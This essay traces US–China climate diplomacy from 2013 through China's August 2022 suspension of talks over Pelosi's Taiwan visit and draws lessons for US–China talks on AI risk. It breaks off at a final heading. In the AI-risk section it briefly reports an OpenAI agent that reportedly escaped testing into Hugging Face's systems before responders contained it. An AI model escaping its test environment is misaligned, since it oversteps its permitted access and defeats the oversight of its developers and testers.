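# US–China climate talks under Taiwan tensions, and what they suggest for talks on AI risk

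## Taiwan, shared global risks and the practice of suspending talks

In August 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The visit had nothing to do with the climate, and the two countries are the world's largest emitters of greenhouse gases. The suspension raised the question of whether governments can keep talking about a danger to everyone while they quarrel over Taiwan. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because the two countries agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI while no closer to settling the Taiwan dispute.

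### The Taiwan dispute

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, across a strait from mainland China. The Qing Empire ceded the island to Japan in 1895 after losing a war, and Japan held it until 1945. The Republic of China, which revolutionaries had founded on the mainland in 1912, then took it over. Within four years that government had lost a civil war to the Communist Party and retreated to Taiwan, while the victors founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing. For three decades Washington went on recognising the losing side as the government of all China. It switched on 1 January 1979, and has since kept up what the Congressional Research Service, in *Taiwan* (2026), calls close unofficial relations with the island. (The Service is the US Congress's own nonpartisan research staff.)

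The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, but claims it by succession. In a white paper of August 2022, which the Chinese Consulate General in Penang's *Development of China* page reproduces, Beijing argues that in 1949 a new government took over an existing state whose territory, including Taiwan, did not change. Beijing also cites the UN General Assembly's 1971 vote to give China's seat to the People's Republic, though the passage it quotes concerns who represents China and does not mention Taiwan. The white paper also describes the division as a scar left by history and presents reunification as indispensable to China's "rejuvenation", which makes it hard for any Chinese leader to concede. Beijing says it prefers peaceful means, but Xi Jinping, China's leader, has refused to rule out force. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, asserts that Taiwan is already a sovereign country.

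Much of the diplomacy depends on two similar phrases. Beijing's one-China *principle* holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its only legal government. Under its own one-China *policy*, the United States recognises the People's Republic as China's only legal government but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) notes that this does not mean endorsing that position. Three joint communiqués with Beijing, one US law and a set of messages to Taiwan's government guide the US policy.

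| Document | Date | What the United States stated or undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Communiqué | 1972 | Did not challenge the view, common to Chinese on both sides of the strait, that Taiwan is part of one China; restated its interest in a peaceful settlement |
| Normalization Communiqué | December 1978 | Recognised the People's Republic; kept only cultural, commercial and other unofficial relations with the people of Taiwan |
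| Taiwan Relations Act | 1979 | Bound itself by law to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability" |
| Six Assurances | July 1982 | Told Taiwan that it had not agreed to an end date for arms sales, to consulting Beijing on them, or to any position on sovereignty |
| August 17 Communiqué | August 1982 | Told Beijing that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales and intended to reduce them gradually |

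The table shows that trouble was foreseeable. Washington told Taipei that it had not agreed to a date for ending arms sales. A month later, it told Beijing that the sales would shrink.

Beijing's complaint about official visits starts from the word "unofficial" in the 1978 communiqué. When Pelosi landed in Taipei, the Chinese foreign ministry argued that any visit by a leader of the US Congress, in whatever form and for whatever reason, upgrades official exchanges with Taiwan (China Daily, 2022). The Speaker's own announcement, *Pelosi, Congressional Delegation Statement on Visit to Taiwan* (2022), made that charge easier to bring by calling the trip the first "official visit" by a Speaker in 25 years. But the same sentence shows that a Speaker had visited before, and the communiqué doesn't list who may travel. The dispute is over whether a trip by a legislator, whom the president does not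 command, counts as an act of the US government, and Beijing thinks it obviously does. The relationship's unofficial status was always partly a matter of form. The American Institute in Taiwan, which handles the relationship, is a nonprofit corporation, but US government personnel staff its Taipei office and do much of what an embassy does.

On arms the Chinese case is stronger on the text. The August 1982 communiqué contains an American intention to reduce sales gradually, and in December 2025 Washington announced a package of about $11 billion, the largest ever. The American answer has two parts. The United States gave that undertaking with Beijing's professed policy of peaceful reunification "in mind", so a more threatening China weakens it. And the Taiwan Relations Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, directs the President and Congress to set the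 amount of arms "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". China's wishes do not enter into it. The two texts pull further apart as the Chinese military grows, because Taiwan's needs grow with it. (The Act leaves open whether the United States would itself fight for Taiwan, a silence usually called strategic ambiguity.)

Better diplomacy seems unlikely to resolve these tensions, which don't appear to come from a misunderstanding. US law supports further arms sales, and members of Congress decide for themselves whether to visit Taiwan. A separate Congressional Research Service (2026) briefing on Taiwan's defence records that Chinese leaders have told their American counterparts that Taiwan is "the first red line". China has tended to respond with shows of force. It stepped up military operations near Taiwan after Pelosi's visit, and in December 2025 it held a large exercise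 around the island that state-affiliated media presented as a response to the arms package. A US–China channel, meaning a standing arrangement for officials to discuss one subject, is therefore likely to face a Taiwan crisis if it lasts more than a few years.

### Two dangers that cross borders

Climate change is the textbook case of a global commons problem, a harm that crosses borders and that no country can prevent alone, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, and a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. As a made-up example, if cutting a tonne costs a country $50 and prevents $100 of harm worldwide, $15 of it in that country, the world gains $50 but the country loses $35. Each country would therefore do better to wait for others to cut, but if they all wait, nobody cuts. Talks cannot remove that temptation, but they can make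 one country's cuts depend on another's and let each country see whether others are cutting too.

China and the United States together produce about two fifths of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so their choices noticeably affect the global total. The European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) puts that total at 54.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, excluding changes in land use such as deforestation. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) uses the same data and gives China's share as 29.5% and the American share as 11.1%. Even if both countries stopped emitting, about 32 billion tonnes a year would remain. Both shares are higher in counts that include only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. China's is then 32%, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), and the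 American share is 13%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from the Australian science agency CSIRO.

The damage also builds up. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C, less than four years' worth at the current rate. So a year without agreement does harm, even though no single missed meeting causes an identifiable disaster.

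Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of mass harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A terrorist group might use a model to help make a pathogen, an automated system might shut down a power grid by mistake, or a system might pursue a course of action that its operators can no longer stop. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, borrows a similar grouping from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunction, and "systemic" risks. The systemic risks Xiao discusses include children's safety and lost jobs, which are serious matters for two governments to discuss but mostly not catastrophic in this sense.

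Risks of this kind cross borders most plainly when the harm itself travels. A pathogen spreads with the people who carry it, and malicious code moves over the same networks as other data. Xiao cites a recent incident, though not a catastrophic one, in which an agent made by the American company OpenAI reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own. Responders contained it with help from an open-source model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

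In Xiao's other route, most of the harm would come from a government's reaction to an AI failure, and the original fault could be quite small. An AI system in one country might malfunction and disrupt the other country's infrastructure, or raise a false warning. The affected government may have little time and even less information, and if it already distrusts the other side, it may mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate.

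AI safety is partly a commons problem too, since a developer that holds back a model for more testing bears the delay alone while everyone shares the added safety. But nobody has an estimate of catastrophic AI risk comparable to those for each country's emissions, which scientists can calculate by one consistent method from data on activities such as burning fuel. Reasonable people disagree about how large the AI risk is.

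### Linkage and insulation

Linkage means making talks or concessions on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. Insulation means continuing talks on one subject regardless of a dispute about another. For example, two countries might share a river and both claim an island at its mouth, while their engineers exchange flood readings each spring. One government would be using linkage if it withheld its readings until the other pulled its patrol boats back from the island. If the engineers kept exchanging readings regardless of what the boats did, the governments would be insulating the flood exchange from the island dispute.

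The example also shows why linkage is odd when the danger is shared. Withholding the readings puts pressure on the neighbour only because the readings are useful. The government that withholds them stops receiving the neighbour's readings in return, so it has only its own when the next flood comes.

Beijing defended the 2022 suspension in these terms. The foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin called the one-China principle the political foundation of the relationship and said the United States must bear all the consequences of the suspension, as Xinhua reported in *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension* (2022). Hou (2022) reported in *China suspends climate talks with US* that a senior climate expert called political trust a fundamental premise of any cooperation between the two countries. On this view, the climate talks had always depended on political trust, and Pelosi's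 visit removed it. The argument has no obvious limit, because if trust over Taiwan must come before any cooperation, it must also come before cooperation on AI.

The United States also ties Taiwan to other issues in its dealings with China. In May 2026 President Donald Trump said he was holding back a further $14 billion of arms for Taiwan and called the package "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The next month Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that Washington does not consult Beijing on such sales and that its Taiwan policy had not changed. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a Chinese official could reasonably believe Trump's.

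### What a suspension can stop

"The talks stopped" can describe different situations. Official meetings, where delegations with a mandate negotiate texts that bind or at least embarrass their governments, may stop. Informal contact between the negotiators may or may not stop too. People who have bargained with each other for years can still call privately, which can keep work going on a half-finished draft even though it commits nobody. Each country can also act at home without a foreign counterpart.

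In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), the Chinese ministry suspended "talks on climate change" but did not mention private contact or China's own climate policy, which left both possible. Domestic action can achieve a lot without talks. The Global Carbon Project estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles, and it expects fossil emissions to fall in 2026 by 0.9% in China and 1.3% in the United States. These figures don't show that the talks were useless, because nobody knows what emissions would have been with more talks or with none, and part of this year's dip in global emissions comes from the oil shock that followed the war in Iran.

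The same division applies to AI, though the balance may be different. Governments can do a good deal alone. The Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and in July Xi called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. A government can also test its own companies' models without foreign help. But it cannot easily find out alone, within hours, whether a strange intrusion from the other country was an attack or a malfunction. For that it needs someone in the other country who will answer its call, and it would lose that contact if a suspension extended to informal communication.

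A single case can refute a general claim, and the suspension of climate talks in August 2022 is evidence against the claim that a shared danger is enough by itself to keep governments talking. The case can also suggest a mechanism to look for in other talks, such as negotiators staying in touch while their governments do not. But one suspension doesn't show how often Taiwan crises will stop talks. The later return of the climate talks doesn't show why they resumed either, since the danger of global warming and a general improvement in relations may both have contributed. Applying a lesson from climate to AI requires a further argument that the two subjects are alike in whatever made the difference.

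## How the climate channel was built, and the early dispute over linkage, 2013 to July 2022

### From the first working group to Paris

The climate channel that China suspended in 2022 was nine years old. On 13 April 2013, during John Kerry's first trip to China as US Secretary of State, the two governments announced a Climate Change Working Group. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, led it with Xie Zhenhua, then vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. At first, the group had only to list the joint work already under way, look for more, and report to a high-level meeting that summer. By July it had agreed on five projects, including one on heavy trucks, aimed at the largest sources of emissions in both countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group Fact Sheet* (2013).

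The two governments agreed in the channel's founding text, the *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (published by Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 2013), that climate cooperation could "serve as a pillar of the bilateral relationship, build mutual trust and respect". They had therefore linked climate to the rest of the relationship from the beginning, hoping that climate work would improve the rest. Eight years later, in the dispute over linkage, Beijing was arguing that the rest of the relationship had to improve first.

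The channel's best-known product was the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), which Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in Beijing on 12 November. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26% to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20% of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by then. Unlike the American target, China's allowed emissions to keep rising for another decade and a half. Having to go first is the usual difficulty with a global commons problem, and announcing the targets together meant that neither president had to. The presidents also hoped that other countries would announce their own pledges by early 2015, ahead of that year's UN climate conference in Paris.

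It is hard to measure how much the Paris Agreement owed to this channel. Wang and Bland, in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, credit the 2014 announcement mainly to quiet diplomacy by Kerry and Xie. They argue that it pushed China to strengthen its national climate target (the emissions pledge each country files under the Paris Agreement) and to accept rules on transparency. The two delegations also held nine bilateral sessions during the 13-day Paris conference, as Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recalled in Dialogue Earth's *The implications of the US and China suspending climate cooperation*. But Wang and Bland also point out that China was already trying to burn less coal because of its air pollution, so it had its own reasons for some of its promises. The channel probably made the agreement easier to reach, but I would be wary of any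 stronger claim.

The first Trump administration then scrapped the working group, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit*, and took the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Washington caused this first breakdown of the channel, and it had nothing to do with Taiwan. Wang and Bland report that Chinese negotiators cited the withdrawal as a cautionary tale when Kerry came to China in 2021 and 2023.

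Some contact continued through unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II. Throughout 2020 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who headed the Asia Society Policy Institute, brought American and Chinese climate experts together with Xie and John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff. According to the Asia Society, one of the main conclusions was that the two governments needed to re-establish the working group. A plan for reviving the channel therefore already existed when Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Biden made Kerry his climate envoy, and Kerry's counterpart was again Xie.

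### Whether climate could stand alone

Kerry set out the American position at a press briefing on 27 January 2021, a week into the new administration (White House, 2021). Asked by a reporter how he would bring China to the table when relations were so rocky, he listed some of the disputes, including stolen intellectual property and the South China Sea, and promised that they would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate". But he called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize".

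This proposal was meant to insulate climate talks from other disputes. It promised that the talks would continue whatever happened elsewhere, and that the United States would make no concessions on other issues to keep them going. The second promise was partly meant for a domestic audience. Time described Kerry as trying to allay concerns that Biden's team would give ground on other matters to get a climate deal.

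Beijing responded to the second promise the next day, when a reporter from CCTV, the state broadcaster, read it to the foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian and asked for a reaction. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, Zhao first said that China was ready to cooperate on climate change. He then said that cooperation on any one subject, "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", depended on the state of the whole relationship. He added that nobody should expect China's support in global affairs while they "blatantly interfere in China's domestic affairs".

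Zhao answered during a week when the two governments were arguing over Xinjiang, and he did not mention Taiwan. Antony Blinken, the new Secretary of State, had just said that he considered China's treatment of Uyghurs to be genocide. Beijing had stated its linkage in general terms a year and a half before Pelosi's visit, and could apply it to any dispute it considered domestic.

Kerry and Xie met in Shanghai in April and issued a joint statement that did not address whether climate could be treated as a standalone issue. The China Project's *U.S. and China commit to 'taking enhanced climate actions'* nonetheless concluded that China appeared to have accepted the idea, and for a few months it looked as if Beijing might not insist on linkage. But on 21 July Zhao again asked Washington to create "favorable conditions" for cooperation, as reported in CGTN's *China to U.S.: Tackling climate change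 is shared responsibility* (2021).

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, made the case for linkage most sharply on 1 September 2021, when he spoke by video to Kerry, who was in Tianjin, China, for more talks with Xie. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the American side wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis". He warned that if deserts surrounded the oasis, it would sooner or later turn to desert too. (In BusinessWorld's translation, this would happen "very soon".) Wang said the next move was up to the United States and referred Kerry to lists of demands that China had already made. According to Stanway (2021), in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, Kerry told reporters the next day that he had replied to such warnings by saying climate was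 "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon".

Wang had a point about reciprocity, since Washington was asking for help with one of its own priorities while promising in advance to concede nothing on China's. But Wang also told Kerry that climate cooperation served both countries and benefited all mankind. If so, China's cooperation was not a favour that the United States had to return. The two images are also a little misleading, because they liken a government's decision to stop climate talks to a natural event, such as frost killing flowers.

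After the suspension, Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a former climate diplomat, told Dialogue Earth that it was a shift in China's approach. It was a shift in practice, since Beijing had kept talking throughout 2021 despite its own warnings. The day after Wang's warning, Vice-Premier Han Zheng urged Kerry to focus on carrying out the April statement. But Beijing had never publicly agreed to keep climate talks separate from other disputes, and its officials had explicitly rejected the idea at least twice.

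### What the two governments agreed in 2021

The April statement, the *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021), followed talks on 15 and 16 April. By COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, each government intended to produce a long-term strategy for reaching carbon neutrality or net zero emissions. They also promised to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are very potent greenhouse gases, and to direct more international finance towards clean energy in developing countries. On the harder matter of cutting emissions during the 2020s, they agreed only to keep discussing eight topics, including farming and shipping.

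The second agreement, the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), came as a surprise on 10 November, near the end of the Glasgow conference. It was more specific than the first, especially on methane, a gas that leaks from coal mines, gas wells, farms and landfills.

| Subject | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | Had announced an action plan | Intended to develop a national action plan before the next UN conference, in November 2022 | Intended to meet in the first half of 2022 on measuring and reducing emissions |
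| Electricity and coal | Had set a goal of 100% carbon pollution-free electricity by 2035 | Would phase down coal consumption during its 2026–2030 five-year plan and "make best efforts to accelerate this work" | Intended to cooperate on policies for renewables, power transmission and efficiency |
| Next national climate target | Intended to announce a 2035 target in 2025 | Intended to announce a 2035 target in 2025 | |

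Much of this was soft. "Intend" is the most common verb in the declaration, and the American entries in the first two rows both describe steps Washington had already announced. Bernice Lee of Chatham House, a London think tank, noted in Dialogue Earth's roundtable that the declaration brought no new targets from either country, though she thought it improved the mood at the conference. China's move on methane was probably the most substantial part, but Asia Society's *China and the U.S. Agree To 'Enhance Ambition' on Climate* pointed out that China did not join the Global Methane Pledge, an international promise to cut the gas.

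The same analysis gave equal importance to a procedural item: the two governments intended to set up a "Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s" that would meet regularly. The Taiwan crisis later interrupted this group's launch. Its work could include exchanges on policy and technology, joint projects, and meetings with local governments, companies and academics. It was also to review whether the two countries were carrying out what they had agreed in April and November. Because those commitments were so loose, regular review was perhaps the most useful thing the group could offer.

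### Who wanted the talks more

The visible evidence suggests that the United States, or at least Kerry, was keener. Brookings' *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy* cited three people familiar with Kerry's thinking, who said he saw climate as by far the most important issue between the two countries. Kerry travelled to China twice in 2021, and the Chinese foreign ministry made a point of recording that Wang's video meeting took place at Kerry's request. The United States was also under time pressure, because Biden was to host a summit of world leaders on climate on 22 April, only days after the Shanghai talks.

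Kerry told reporters in January 2021 that almost 90% of the world's emissions came from outside the United States, so "We could go to zero tomorrow and the problem isn't solved." China alone produced about 30%. By this reasoning, Washington needed Beijing's cooperation, and Chinese officials could see that too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that Chinese policymakers were reluctant to give Washington easy political wins on climate without concessions elsewhere.

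China had something at stake too. Wang told Kerry that every official who met the American delegation in Tianjin would have to quarantine for two weeks, and that they were willing to do so. The Glasgow Declaration also helped China avoid seeming to have come to the conference empty-handed, in the Asia Society's view, and smoothed the way for a call between Xi and Biden the following week. These gains in reputation and in relations with Washington mattered to Beijing, but it could hope to get them in other ways, and it could build solar farms without American agreement.

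This difference helps explain why linkage appealed to Beijing, because a threat to stop talking works best on the side that wants the talks more. But a government that hopes to win concessions for cooperating has good reason to look less eager than it is, so China's public reluctance is weak evidence of what its leaders wanted in private.

American critics worried that Washington would make concessions to secure climate cooperation. After the Shanghai meeting, the Wall Street Journal editorial *John Kerry's Climate Kowtow* (2021) asked how much Biden would trade away "in exchange for empty promises". According to Brookings, some of Biden's other advisers were also uneasy because the president had not defined the limits of Kerry's role. The worry was reasonable, because an envoy who believes that climate is the most important issue in the relationship might accept a bargain that colleagues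 responsible for defence or human rights would refuse.

There is little sign that the United States made such concessions. Neither of the 2021 agreements contains a US commitment on Taiwan, Xinjiang or tariffs, and Time noted that Biden's team had kept the previous administration's description of China's conduct in Xinjiang as genocide. But the US could also have made concessions by withholding a speech or delaying a sanction, and neither would appear in a joint statement, so the published record can't fully settle whether the critics were right.

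A different criticism has held up better. The Lowy Institute's *Washington risks unsustainable climate policy* argued that treating climate as a separate issue underestimated how much sovereignty mattered to China. On this view, the greater risk was that Kerry would refuse to make concessions on other issues, as he had promised, and find that China would not keep climate separate from them. That is closer to what happened in August 2022 than the fear that he would concede too much.

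### Planning the working group

Two weeks after Glasgow, a Chinese environment official promised to help set up the working group as soon as possible, according to *China vows to soon set up working group with US* (Hou, 2021). Setting it up took much longer than the promise suggested. Because of Covid restrictions, the two sides met mostly by video. Xie later said that in one year his team and Kerry's met 31 times by video and four times in person. Jonathan Pershing, Kerry's deputy until early 2022, thought this was a drawback. "A lot of information is exchanged over a cup of tea," he said in *The Carbon Brief Interview* (You, 2022).

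The talks moved faster once the envoys could travel. Kerry and Xie met in Berlin, Davos and Stockholm in the spring of 2022. At Davos on 24 May, Kerry said the two sides were close to agreeing on the group's structure and how it would make decisions (Prengaman, *At Davos, Kerry cites progress on China-US climate group*, Associated Press).

By the summer it was fairly clear that Kerry and Xie would oversee the group, with technical specialists leading several strands of work under them. Pershing expected a formal group of government officials and a second group of expert advisers, drawn partly from universities. They would talk mainly about policy, such as how to keep a power grid reliable as it uses more wind and solar, because competition between the two countries had made it harder to work together on technology, Pershing explained. Rivalry had thus narrowed the agenda well before any crisis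 over Taiwan, though Kerry seemed less resigned to this and suggested at Davos that the United States might "help with technology of some kind".

The two countries bargained over the topics. People with knowledge of the discussions told Climate Home News that the list was likely to include methane, clean electricity, forests and action by cities. The first three were thought to be American priorities, while China had pushed for the last. After months of preparatory talks, officials and experts were due to hold their first formal meeting in September 2022.

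Woodroofe, who had lobbied for the group, saw the plan as hard-won progress and described the first meeting as "quite imminent". Belinda Schäpe, a researcher at the climate think tank E3G, told Dialogue Earth that little had come of the bilateral channels since Glasgow. Both assessments seem fair. In nine months the two governments had worked out an agenda and most of a structure, but the group had not yet met or produced any identifiable cuts in emissions.

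The plan had both presidents' support. Biden and Xi spoke by phone on 28 July 2022, and a US official told reporters afterwards that the first part of the call covered areas where the two countries could work together, "with particular focus on climate change and health security" (White House, *Background Press Call on President Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping*, 2022). The presidents told their teams to follow up. According to *Readout of President Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping*, Biden also told Xi that the United States strongly opposed unilateral efforts to change the status quo across the Taiwan Strait. Five days later Pelosi landed in Taipei, and the September meeting never took place.

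## August 2022: China suspends the climate talks

### The warnings and the visit

Chinese officials tried for months to stop Pelosi's trip, and by late July they were warning against it publicly. A defence ministry spokesperson said that Washington "must not arrange" the visit and that the Chinese military would take "strong measures" against outside interference, according to AP's *China gives Biden fiery warning on Taiwan during 3-hour call* (2022). Xi raised Taiwan in the 28 July phone call, in which he and Biden also endorsed climate work. By Beijing's account, he warned Biden that "those who play with fire will perish by it". An American official would not confirm those exact words, according to Axios' *Xi warns Biden not to "play with fire" on Taiwan* (2022). Beijing also made a vague threat of "serious consequences" if Pelosi went.

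Biden had told reporters that the US military was against Pelosi's trip, but politicians from both parties were arguing that she should not back down (NPR, *Biden and China's Xi discuss tensions over Taiwan*, 2022). Biden had no authority to stop the trip.

Other members of Congress had visited Taiwan only months earlier without causing a crisis, and Pelosi later asked why her trip had drawn so much attention. Beijing cited her rank. The Speaker is second in line to the presidency, and no Speaker had visited since Newt Gingrich in 1997, according to South China Morning Post's *China-US relations*. Wang Wenbin, the foreign ministry spokesperson, added that Pelosi had flown in on a US military aircraft. This is the most awkward of China's points for Washington because the military answers to the president. It weakens the claim that the executive branch had nothing to do with the visit, though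 it doesn't show that Biden wanted it.

Pelosi landed in Taipei on the night of 2 August and said that the world faced "a choice between autocracy and democracy". Hua Chunying, another ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that the visit was about China's sovereignty, not democracy (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 3, 2022*). Hua also promised "resolute, strong, and effective" countermeasures, according to China's State Council.

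China first responded with military exercises, which it began on 4 August in six zones around Taiwan. That day it fired an estimated 11 ballistic missiles, which landed northeast, east and southeast of the island, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and NSC Coordinator* (2022). Japan said that five missiles had landed in its claimed exclusive economic zone and that it believed four others had flown over Taiwan. That evening the White House summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, to protest. By 5 August China had reported that more than 100 warplanes and 10 warships were taking part, according to AP's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). The foreign ministry announced its eight countermeasures the same day. The exercises were due to end on 7 August, but the Chinese military continued them.

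### The eight countermeasures

The announcement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs consisted of one sentence blaming Pelosi for visiting "in disregard of China's strong opposition", followed by eight numbered lines with no explanation.

| No. | What China did | Subject | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancelled | Theater commanders' talk | Contact between the officers who command each country's forces in a region |
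| 2 | Cancelled | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Working meetings between the two defence departments |
| 3 | Cancelled | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Safety between the two militaries at sea |
| 4 | Suspended | Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Return of Chinese nationals who had migrated illegally to the United States |
| 5 | Suspended | Legal assistance in criminal matters | Help with each other's criminal investigations |
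| 6 | Suspended | Cooperation against transnational crime | Crime that crosses borders |
| 7 | Suspended | Counternarcotics cooperation | Illegal drugs, above all fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it |
| 8 | Suspended | Talks on climate change | The envoys' negotiations and the planned climate working group |

Washington wanted most of the contacts that China cut. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, pointed out that China had cut contact on the Biden administration's top priorities but spared talks on trade and the economy, arguably China's own top priority. Beijing likely made this exception because it hoped Biden would lift Trump's tariffs on Chinese imports, according to *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022). China's choice of which talks to suspend makes sense as linkage, since it put pressure on the side that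 wanted them more.

The military items fit this explanation less well. A collision between two warships could start a fight that neither government wants, so cancelling the meetings meant to prevent one also made China less safe. But China had done this before. According to The Diplomat, in 2010 Beijing cut off military contacts for roughly a year after an American arms sale to Taiwan. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, complained that "only in the military-to-military arena" had China held progress on security hostage. In 2022 Beijing extended the practice to talks on drugs, crime and the climate. For anyone planning talks on a new subject, this expansion matters more than the suspension itself, because it shows that China may suspend talks on subjects it previously left alone.

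Some contact continued. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesperson, said some lines between military officials remained open, and senior officials from both countries had kept meeting about the dispute. On 8 August a reporter asked Wang Wenbin which subjects the two governments could still discuss. Wang named none and said any dialogue needed "sincerity in the first place", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 8, 2022*.

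### "Cancelled" and "suspended"

Several people were encouraged by China's choice of the word "suspend". Yao Lixia of the National University of Singapore told S&P Global (2022) that "suspension" implied the climate talks would probably resume. Kerry thought so too. Energy Bulletin reported that he told a New York Times climate event, "They suspended — they didn't terminate," and said the choice of word was conscious.

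Alternatively, the ministry may simply have chosen verbs that suited the nouns, since people normally cancel a meeting and suspend cooperation. In *ITOW*, a translation of the Chinese text by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research institute, the three cancelled items are a phone call, a working meeting and a meeting on maritime security. The other items are continuing activities.

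Later events give the hopeful reading only partial support. Formal climate talks resumed in November 2022, a little over three months after the announcement. Military contacts were still not back to normal in September 2023, when senior officials were still discussing how to resume them, according to Kendrick's *A Maltese meeting between the US and China*. But the two governments did not agree to restore counternarcotics cooperation, which China had also only "suspended", until the presidents' summit in November 2023, fifteen months after the announcement, when they also agreed to restore the cancelled military talks. One crisis is too little to settle the matter, but the subject of the talks seems to have mattered more than whether China called them suspended or cancelled. For climate, a UN conference in November 2022 was already due to bring both envoys together.

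### Whom the suspension punished

Kerry replied on 5 August that suspending cooperation "doesn't punish the United States – it punishes the world", and especially poorer countries. He called the decision "disappointing and misguided", according to E&E News. *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress* quotes his general rule against linkage: "No country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences." Kirby called the suspension "fundamentally irresponsible" (Deccan Herald's *China can lower tensions over Taiwan by ending drills*). Blinken said in Manila on 6 August that the two countries should not "hold hostage" cooperation on matters of global concern (Interaksyon's *Blinken chides China's 'irresponsible' cut in U.S. communication channels*).

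The moral argument is good, because if less cooperation means more warming, some of the harm falls on people in low-lying countries who have no part in the quarrel over Taiwan. But Kerry's slogan was less accurate in saying that the suspension did not punish the United States. The administration badly wanted the talks, and Kerry spent the following weeks publicly asking China to resume them. Beijing would have had little reason to suspend them if doing so had not punished the United States at all.

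Chinese officials rejected the charge. Ambassador Qin told a business forum that "the US cannot represent the whole world" and that cooperation in any area depended on the general atmosphere of relations, China Daily reported. The fullest official answer is in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, which the ministry published. Wang again appealed to the one-China principle and said that the visit had taken place with the US government's "connivance and support". China had warned that the visit would disrupt cooperation, and Wang said, "We said it and we mean it."

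Wang also accused Washington of hypocrisy. The US Supreme Court had just limited the powers of the Environmental Protection Agency to curb greenhouse gases, and the United States was penalising Chinese solar companies over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Xie made much the same argument in an interview with Hou (2022), in *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*. He brought up the US decision in 2001 to abandon the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, and complained that rich countries had not delivered the $100 billion a year they had promised to poorer ones by 2020. Although Kerry had called him a friend, Xie did not depart from his government's position in public.

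The complaint about solar panels has some merit. Mo Zhengchun of the Innovative Green Development Program, a Chinese think tank, told S&P Global that China did not believe the United States treated climate as a standalone subject, since it was increasingly tying its climate plans to trade and national security. A law that keeps out cheap solar panels does sacrifice some climate benefit for another goal. But that law addresses forced labour in making the panels, whereas China suspended the climate talks over Pelosi's trip, which had nothing to do with methane or coal.

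The argument from political trust is harder to accept. Hou quoted an unnamed climate expert who said it was "unimaginable" for two nations to cooperate once they had become enemies. Yet Xie said in his interview that China was in close communication with the United States, among others, under the UN climate treaties. If a loss of trust had made climate cooperation impossible, that contact should have ended too. Only the bilateral talks stopped, which suggests that the suspension was a choice about where to apply pressure, not an unavoidable result of the visit. This fits what Kerry told the Financial Times in late August, that the order had come "from the highest level" in China (Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*).

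### What stopped and what went on

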